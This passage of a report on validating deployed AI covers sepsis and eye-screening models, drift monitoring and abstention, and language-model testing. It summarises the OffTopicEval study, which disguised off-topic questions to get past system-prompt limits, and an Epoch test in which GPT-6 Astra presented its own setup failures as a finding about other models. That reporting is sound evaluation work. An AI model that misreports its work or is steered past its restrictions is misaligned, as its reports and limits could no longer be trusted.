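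The alerts were live during the study, which may have made the model look better than it was. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by silently testing an untuned copy on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they counted each hospitalisation once, using its highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86. When they repeatedly checked recent scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences.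 Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but an early false alarm could then silence a later correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. A hospital should therefore test the model with the alert settings it plans to use.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

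### A local test that reports more than an average

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, tested its tuned copy of the second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues calculated how many cases they needed, then ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher because 68 per cent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they were fairly easy to tell apart from the patients who were sick. A hospital that wants warnings about patients on its wards should give little weight to the 0.89.

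Dutta and colleagues also scored the same outputs against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.94 under one based on the government's hospital quality measure. The patients and the scores were identical, so the whole difference came from the definition. A deployer should choose the definition that fits its purpose before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that gives the highest AUROC.

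### How many cases are enough?

If a deployer checks *n* random cases and finds no errors, the 3/*n* limit applies, as it did to Pieces' clinical summaries. The limit is the error rate *p* at which a system would get through all *n* cases without an error only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no errors, the deployer can estimate an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of cases. This rule of three gives a limit of 5 per cent for 60 cases, 1 per cent for 300 and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. If the test does find errors, the deployer needs an ordinary confidence interval instead. For example, 15 errors in 300 cases suggest a true error rate between about 3 and 8 per cent.

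Each subgroup needs its own count. If 30 of the 300 cases are children and the system gets them all right, its error rate for children could still be almost 10 per cent.

Only patients who have a disease can be used to measure how often a system misses it. Tuttle and colleagues' data included 7,647 hospitalisations of people under 34, but only 54 involved sepsis. The model caught 35 per cent of those, compared with 62 per cent across all ages. With so few cases, the true figure for people under 34 could be anywhere from about 24 to 49 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to show a real weakness. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of hospitalisations across all ages, so a random sample would need about 9,000 hospitalisations to include 300 cases.

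Deployers can save effort by sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately, but they need to check some unflagged cases to learn how many the system misses. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 200 of those turn out to be ill. Reviewers then check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged patients and find nobody ill. Up to 1 per cent of the 9,000, or 90 people, could still be ill, so the system may have caught as few as 200 out of 290, or 69 per cent.

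### Monitoring without correct answers

The correct answers needed to check a system's accuracy can be expensive to get or slow to arrive. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, a deployer can watch the system's inputs, outputs or confidence.

To watch the inputs, it can use a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch and estimates how often a difference that large would arise by chance. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe several. For a single measurement such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions:

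$$Z = \max_z \lvert F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{recent}}(z) \rvert$$

If 40 per cent of reference images and 65 per cent of recent ones fall below a certain brightness, and no other brightness level gives a bigger gap, *Z* is 0.25. With 200 images in each batch, chance would rarely produce a gap above about 0.14, so a gap of 0.25 raises an alarm. With 20 images in each, the gap would have to exceed 0.4 to raise one. A deployer that tests 32 measurements at once needs a stricter limit for each, or chance alone will cause frequent alarms. Other tests compare many measurements together.

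Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. Their monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the X-ray classifier's AUROC stayed fairly stable. In a separate simulation that raised the share of male patients, the test detected a 40 per cent increase with batches of 4,000 images but never raised an alarm with batches of 500. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

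A monitor can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs. A monitor of those features raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did. Output monitors were best at predicting when the classifiers' probabilities would become less accurate, but a monitor of the features was best at predicting when the classifiers would get worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.

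The simplest output to watch is the share of cases the system flags. In the 2021 Michigan data, the model flagged 18 per cent of hospitalisations. A rise to 20 per cent could have meant that sepsis had become nearly three times as common, or that the false positive rate had risen from 17 to 19 per cent. A deployer cannot tell which from the flag rate alone, and the rate can also stay level when two changes cancel out.

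Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy from confidence scores. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) treats a model's average confidence as a natural predictor of its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. If a system is right on 90 per cent of test cases, they find the confidence level *t* that 90 per cent of those cases exceed. Then

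$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \text{share of new cases with confidence above } t$$

If the model's confidence exceeds the threshold *t* in only 82 per cent of this month's cases, its estimated accuracy is 82 per cent. In experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method works only if a given level of confidence still corresponds to roughly the same accuracy as it did in the test, and distribution shift can change that.

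### Why inputs alone cannot settle accuracy

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs without assuming something about how the correct answers relate to those inputs. Suppose, for example, that software flags every patient with a fever as having a certain illness. In its test of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 ill people had a fever, as did 90 of the 900 others, so the software was right 89 per cent of the time. At a new site, 310 of 1,000 patients have a recorded fever, compared with 170 in the test.

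| What changed at the new site | Patients who are ill | Accuracy | Flagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness is more common, and fever is as frequent as before among both ill and well people | 300 | 87% | 77% |
| More people have a fever, and a feverish person is as likely to be ill as before | About 163 | 82% | 47% |
| A faulty thermometer adds 140 false fevers at random | 100 | 76% | 27% |

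The software receives the same inputs in all three rows, so someone has to find out which patients are ill, or at least what caused the extra fevers, to know which row applies.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, found the same problem with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated its F1 score by reweighting old cases with known answers to match the new inputs. When customers had really become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When a data fault had wrongly recorded half the customers as inactive, it was off by 0.16. A method designed for data faults was off by 0.05 in that case but by 0.41 when behaviour had really changed. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming the score had stayed the same.

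Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they occur and reproducing them in old cases with known answers. A hospital that discovers a faulty thermometer could add the same error to its test data and measure how it affects accuracy, without waiting for new diagnoses.

| Method | What the deployer must assume |
|---|---|
| Local validation | The sample is random, the answers are right, and neither the system nor the mix of cases has changed since |
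| Two-sample test on inputs | Changes that affect accuracy show up in the chosen measurements |
| Tracking the flag rate | Either the condition is as common as before or the error rates are unchanged |
| Reweighting old cases | The right answer for a given input has not changed, and the old cases include every kind of new one |
| Estimating from confidence | A given level of confidence is as trustworthy as it was in the test |

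Only local validation measures errors on the deployer's current cases, so the other methods are best used to decide when to repeat it. After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest a smaller first step, which is to have someone establish the correct answers for the recent cases that look least like the reference batch. If the system does well even on those, the change is less worrying. If it does badly, the deployer still needs a random sample to learn the overall error rate.

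### Can small deployers afford it?

Many hospitals do not test their predictive models. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, analysed by University of Minnesota researchers, about 65 per cent used such models. Of those, 61 per cent evaluated them for accuracy and only 44 per cent checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, so some of the evaluations may have been much weaker than the one at Mass General Brigham.

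Small hospitals may also have too few cases to measure a system's miss rate quickly, even with unlimited money and staff. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together, they had between 19 and 102 sepsis cases in more than five months, depending on the definition of sepsis. A single hospital of that size would need years to measure its miss rate precisely.

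Hospitals can get around this by testing together. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study followed one protocol, analysed their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation-based feasibility study, explores a shared service for monitoring AI tools after they go into use. A regional group could also share the cost of the staff who write the protocol and check the diagnoses.

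A hospital can rely on shared results only if they come from similar hospitals using the same version of the system. An average across the nine networked hospitals would have misled the one with an AUROC of 0.54. A hospital that lacks the resources to tune the second version of Epic's model should also look for tests of untuned copies, like the one in Boston, because results from tuned copies may not apply.

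Each member of the group should still check a small random sample of its own, which is enough to expose a very bad system. A tool that is wrong on one case in five has a 3.5 per cent chance of making no errors in 15 cases. For rare conditions such as sepsis, the hospital should add a separate sample of confirmed cases, since 15 random patients would probably include none.

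## What should a system do with an input outside its operating envelope?

A system should usually ask for a better input first. If that fails, it should pass the case to a person, provided people make fewer mistakes on such cases than the system does. It could also refuse to answer, answer with a warning, or fall back to a simpler method. Refusing or passing the case on is called abstention, and its drawback is that somebody still needs an answer.

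### Counting the errors

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs. It is wrong on 3 per cent of the 850 inside its operating envelope and on 25 per cent of the 150 outside.

| What happens to the 150 | Errors on the 850 | Errors on the 150 | All errors | People without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system answers | 25.5 | 37.5 | 63 | 0 |
| The system refuses | 25.5 | 0 | 25.5 | 150 |
| People who err 10% of the time answer | 25.5 | 15 | 40.5 | 0 |
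| People who err 30% of the time answer | 25.5 | 45 | 70.5 | 0 |

Refusing produces the fewest errors but withholds about 112 correct answers. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as no answer.

Passing the cases on reduces errors only if people are wrong less than 25 per cent of the time. The untrained reviewers of face photographs showed that this isn't guaranteed. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes sending unfamiliar inputs to a person, but adjusts the boundary for doing so because the algorithm may still do better on some of them.

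Asking for a better input can work better than any of these options. If staff can replace 120 of the 150 inputs with good ones, the system will get about 3.6 of those wrong. If people handle the other 30 and err 10 per cent of the time, they will get 3 wrong. Including the errors on inputs that were already inside the envelope, the total is 32.1, and everybody gets an answer.

In practice, a deployer seldom knows the 25 per cent figure, but can measure it by testing the system silently on the refused inputs, as hospitals did with the sepsis model.

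### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so screening staff photograph the back of patients' eyes. Google developed software that looks for the disease in these photographs and rejects any that fall below a quality threshold.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using eye-screening software in 11 Thai clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car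 or couldn't easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of clinics referring these patients automatically. She says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but does not say how accurate the specialists were on those images.

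Specialists are not always more accurate than the software. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study at nine Thai sites, specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists. Those figures do not show which would be more accurate on the rejected images alone.

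### Does asking for a better photograph work?

Asking the operator to retake a rejected image has worked well in trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AEYE-DS with operators who had never photographed a retina (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). If the software rejected an image, the operator could try up to three times, then give the patient drops to widen the pupils and try three more times. About 99 per cent of patients ended up with usable images, and roughly nine in ten never needed the drops. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, and they excluded people with blurred vision or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. An older system, IDx-DR, got usable images from 96.1 per cent of 900 patients in its main trial, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.

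In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 31.0 per cent of patients had at least one eye that a grader could not assess from the photographs taken before drops. The drops reduced this to 11.4 per cent.

Routine use has been less successful. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographts after Google's system had screened about 600,000 patients. Clinics took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed. The software still rejected 20.9 per cent of the sample, while specialists rejected 13.1 per cent. So at least 351 of the 947 photographs the software rejected were good enough for a specialist to grade. This result differs from the trials partly because the trials counted patients after the last attempt, while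 Brant and colleagues counted photographs.

Brant and colleagues point out that a hospital could in principle lower the rejection threshold. But the software would then grade worse photographs than those used to measure its published accuracy, so the hospital would have to measure the software's accuracy again.

Refusals also affect some groups more than others. In India the software rejected 32.5 per cent of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9 per cent of the rest. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that participants in this large British health study whose eye images were ungradable were older, more deprived, more often male or non-White, and in worse health.

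Accuracy figures can hide how often a system refuses an input. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies of eye-screening AI left ungradable images out of their results. A vendor can make a system look more accurate by having it refuse more of the difficult cases, so a buyer should ask for the refusal rate along with the error rate.

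### What happens to the people refused?

Many people whose eye photographs are unusable turn out not to have retinopathy, but some do. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose photographs were unusable at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6 per cent had no retinopathy, 10.0 per cent had it, and 28.4 per cent still had unusable photographs.

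Scotland's programme gives such people a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope, so it doesn't depend on a good photograph. The programme had only recently begun to enter the results routinely in its central database, so the study provides little evidence of how well this fallback worked. A fallback method needs its own accuracy figure, just as the main system does.

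A referral helps only if the patient goes. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to follow up 64 patients in rural Punjab whom a clinic had referred because of signs of disease. The researchers reached 28 by phone. Nine of them had followed the advice, but five of those nine had gone to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Patients with an unusable photograph may have even less reason to travel, because they have been told nothing about their eyes.

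Patients are also less likely to attend a referral if they have to wait for their result. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a Rwandan trial in which 51.5 per cent of patients attended their referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6 per cent when they waited for a human grader. If only half of the 150 people in the worked example saw the specialist, 75 would still have no answer.

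### Do people heed warnings?

In an online study reported in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw health predictions with a confidence score based on how familiar the input was. They said they trusted low-scoring predictions less and were less willing to act on them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would have made better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a less encouraging experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which people relied on an AI system more for unfamiliar inputs, where it was less accurate.

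A stronger measure is to hide the doubtful answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who used written cases to decide how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of the three possible causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), which have different treatments. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software replaced predictions likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

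| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Those who had used decision-support tools before were much less affected, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold, which no real system could do.

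A deployer who wants to know whether passing cases to people will help should measure how often those people are wrong after they see the message, because their error rate without any AI may be too low an estimate.

The wording and layout of the message also matter. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues found that people doing a conservation task were significantly more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. They saw either the AI's whole output or none of it, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw some predictions next to a gap. The visible predictions may have drawn the clinicians' attention away from the missing one. A hospital could test hiding all three predictions until the clinician has recorded a first opinion.

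### Who should be able to override a refusal?

People under time pressure will look for ways around a refusal, as the Thai nurses did when they edited images. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* describes another way. EyeArt, the software used by the researchers in Oslo, couldn't analyse one eye alone, so if one eye was ungradable, it reported both as ungradable. The researchers uploaded the gradable eye's images for both eyes and got a result. That was a sensible way to use a good photograph in a research project, but in a clinic it could leave a record of two healthy eyes when nobody had assessed one of them.

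Staff should therefore have a way to override the system, or they will invent one that leaves no record. Ideally, the person who uses it should be qualified to decide the case without the system, and preferably not be under pressure from a queue of people waiting. That person should normally give their own answer, as the Thai specialists did, rather than force the system to produce one. If waiting would be dangerous and only the system can answer, the output should carry a notice that no accuracy figure applies to it.

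For each refusal, the log should contain:

- the original input, and every retaken or edited version
- the limit that the input failed, with the measured value
- the software version and threshold
- who overrode the refusal, and why
- the correct answer, once somebody knows it

The last item makes it possible to judge the limit. If the system's answers after overrides are nearly always right, the limit may be too strict. If many are wrong, the staff need a better way to handle those cases.

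### Testing the input check

All of this depends on a check that detects unsuitable inputs, and some products' checks miss most or all of them. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) studied a Danish product, RetinaLyze, in ten general practices. RetinaLyze is supposed to return a grey result when a photograph is too poor to analyse. It never did, although expert reviewers judged 68 of the photographs (18.6 per cent) ungradable. The practices had also told staff to judge the quality themselves, but a few relied on the software. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues found that another product's check caught only 4 of 50 ungradable eyes.

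An eye clinic later took better photographs of the Danish patients' eyes, so the correct answers are known even for the poor images. The published counts imply that RetinaLyze was right on 58 of the 62 poor images in the analysis, a higher share than on the good ones. But 58 of those 62 eyes were healthy, so a program that called every eye healthy would also have been right on 58. RetinaLyze missed two of the four diseased eyes. A system that detects no disease can therefore have a low overall error rate on unsuitable inputs if most of the people tested are healthy.

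Before relying on a check, a deployer can test it on unsuitable inputs. For eye screening, these would include blurred and dark photographs, eyes with cataracts, the same eye submitted twice, and pictures that don't show an eye at all. The deployer needs to count the results for each kind separately, and can use the rule of three to decide how many examples of each to include. The test also needs plenty of suitable photographs, because otherwise a check that rejected everything would pass.

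Human readers disagree about which photographs are unsuitable. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that readers in one American programme rated between 3 and 27 per cent of images ungradable. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, one grader assessed 46 of the 105 images that a retina specialist had called ungradable, and found no disease in 34 of those 46. Several experts should therefore label the test images, and the people who receive the cases the software refuses should take the same test as the software.

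The deployer should repeat the test after a software update or a change of camera, and check whether staff notice a rejection and retake the photograph. Between tests, monitoring the refusal rate is an easy way to spot a failure. If the check accepts several hundred photographs in a row from busy clinics, where patients have small pupils and the lighting is imperfect, the most likely explanation is that the check isn't working.

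## Can a general-purpose language model have an operating envelope?

No single operating envelope can cover everything people do with a general-purpose language model, but a product built on one for a narrow task can have its own. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reply to whatever the user types, so their developers don't know whether the next message will ask for a poem, a tax calculation or a diagnosis. An eye-screening program, by contrast, has one task and one kind of input, so its developers can at least try to list the conditions that matter.

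Written limits are hard to set because nobody has a good list of what makes a message difficult. The newest models' weaknesses are also getting harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are no longer about simple errors or invented facts.

Scores that measure how unfamiliar an input is don't help much either. Developers train these models on so much text that almost any message resembles something in it, even if no one has tested the model on such messages.

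New versions also arrive quickly. The research group Epoch AI published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 26 October 2026, and Mollick was reviewing its successor on 9 November.

### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

Developers usually report a language model's accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering. A software company that looked only at the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

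Epoch has also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had similar index scores, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

The match no longer held in November, when Hong (2026) reported results for six models, including the successors to both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on the index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks and Fable 82 per cent. An employer choosing between them would have learned almost nothing about this 17-point gap from the index.

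None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, so neither percentage is the share of tasks a model can take over. Hong and colleagues explain that a model scored in October may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The tasks also come from one organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might find a different gap between the same two models.

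Benchmarks can mislead even about the ability they are named after. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Many of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract abilities such as reasoning without defining them clearly, and only about 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. If a benchmark's designers haven't defined "reasoning", a deployer can't tell whether its own task requires the same ability.

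### What happens when a person is typing

A benchmark gives the model a complete question, but a member of the public has to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

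The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned each to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person read a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
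| Models in conversation with a person | 66–73% |
| People's final answers after using a model | Under 34.5% |

In about three conversations in ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition, often because the person had left out important symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Even when the model did mention a relevant condition, many people left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. People were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

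The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used the models. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, while people who used them were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent while its users scored below 20. They then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from those that real people struggled with.

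The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in 2024, and all three are now old. A newer model may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. The participants were also only imagining an illness. But a vendor who thinks its newer model has closed the gap would need to show this with real users, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients revealed the gap in 2024.

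### Validate one use at a time

One option is for the deployer to pick a single use, test the whole product on it and restrict the product to that use. Accredited laboratories follow the same rule when they use a method outside its intended scope. The deployer then doesn't need to know how accurate the model is in general or to describe everything it might be asked.

Epoch's experience with Fable 5.1 shows that an organization can rely on a general-purpose model for one task without trusting it with another. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because the model produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But the model produced a cluttered graph when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's house style.

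This approach requires paying to test every use, and a restricted product will turn away people the model could have helped. The approach also depends on the restriction working. Developers usually restrict a language model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow these instructions.

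The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't answer, with examples of suitable refusals. They then sent each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 academic exam questions unrelated to it. They also used a language model to disguise the exam questions. For instance, an algebra problem might become something a patient needs to solve before booking an appointment.

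| Model | Answered on-topic questions | Refused off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 were good at refusing plainly off-topic questions. If 100 of every 1,000 messages were plainly off-topic, an assistant with GPT-5's error rates would answer about 2 of them and wrongly refuse about 9 of the 900 on-topic questions. Some cheaper or older models were far worse, and a deployer may well choose one to save money.

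A model's average can also be a poor guide to a particular assistant. Across all 21 assistants, Llama-3.3 refused 4.2 per cent of the disguised questions, but as a human resources assistant it refused 68.9 per cent. After the model had answered one disguised question in a conversation, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from 99.6 to 53.0 per cent. For some models, refusal rates also depended on language. Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94.2 per cent of off-topic questions in English and 50.5 per cent in Chinese. A deployer therefore has to test its own prompt in each language it offers and over several turns.

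Lei and colleagues tried a simple remedy: they added a line after each user's message telling the model to go back to its system prompt. This worked well for some models and badly for others. Llama-3.3 refused 85.4 per cent of disguised questions, up from 4.2 per cent, and still answered 98.3 per cent of on-topic questions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 56.6 per cent of on-topic questions, down from 96.7 per cent.

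All these results concern questions that are easy to classify. Exam questions, even disguised ones, have little to do with bank accounts or appointments, and the researchers kept an on-topic question only if all three human checkers agreed it was on topic. So the study has no borderline cases, such as a question to a bank's assistant about a type of account it was never meant to cover. Image detectors were much worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs that closely resembled familiar ones, and the same may be true here. For most public services, borderline questions are a bigger worry than disguised exam questions, which few customers are likely to send.

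### Predict success from abilities and demands

Developers would not need to test every use separately if they could predict how a model will do on an untested task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to make such predictions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. They then estimate the tested model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

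For a single scale, a simple version of the relationship is

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{demand})}}$$

A model with an ability of 4 would have a 73 per cent chance of success on a question with a demand of 3, a 50 per cent chance at 4 and a 27 per cent chance at 5. The operating envelope could then be a limit on demand instead of a list of topics. A deployer that needed at least a 95 per cent chance of success would accept only questions with a demand of about 1 or less.

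Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks, using all 18 ratings to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of programs that worked from the question's text, and the advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used to build the predictor. This is the right test for an envelope, because a deployer needs predictions for questions unlike the ones already tested.

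But a new benchmark still consists of complete questions written by someone who knows what to ask. In the medical study, the models did well when given the full scenarios, and accuracy fell because people left out details or missed information in the models' replies. A difficulty rating based on the user's message can't account for a symptom the user never mentioned. The method will also overestimate the chance of success if a task is hard for a reason that none of its 18 scales measures.

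For now, demand ratings are most useful for deciding what to test. A deployer could rate a sample of its users' messages, look for those with higher demands than anything in its test set, and write test questions like them.

### Check the answers instead

A third view is that nobody can define an operating envelope for a model that accepts any text, so deployers should focus on checking its outputs. The best argument for this is that some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. If a program passes a thorough set of tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the request resembled anything in a benchmark.

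This works less well when checking takes as much skill as doing the task. In one of Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it, because spotting the mistake required looking at how the experiment was set up.

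A second language model could do some of the checking, but its judgments may be biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Before using a model as a checker, a deployer should give it answers with known errors and count how many of the errors it catches.

There would be less to check if models reliably declined to answer when they should. The test lab Signal65 measured how often 2026 models made up an answer when the documents they were given did not contain one. The rate was 0.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, 7.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, a public service that received 500 such questions a month would send out about 4, 38 or 52 invented answers, depending on the model it chose.

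Fable 5.1's result is very good and weakens the case for treating every untested question as dangerous, but a deployer also needs to know how often the model declines questions that the documents do answer. A model may need to hold back because a document is missing, or because the user has left out the fact that determines how a documented rule applies. Models that act for a user, by sending emails or changing files, also have to recognise when not to act, which is the subject of *AgentAbstain* (2026).

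A person who asks for advice usually lacks the knowledge to check the answer, so the safest approach for advice to the public is to test the system on that particular use and check a sample of its answers to catch what the tests missed. When an engineer asks for code and has good tests to run it against, checking the output may be enough.

### A benefits-advice chatbot

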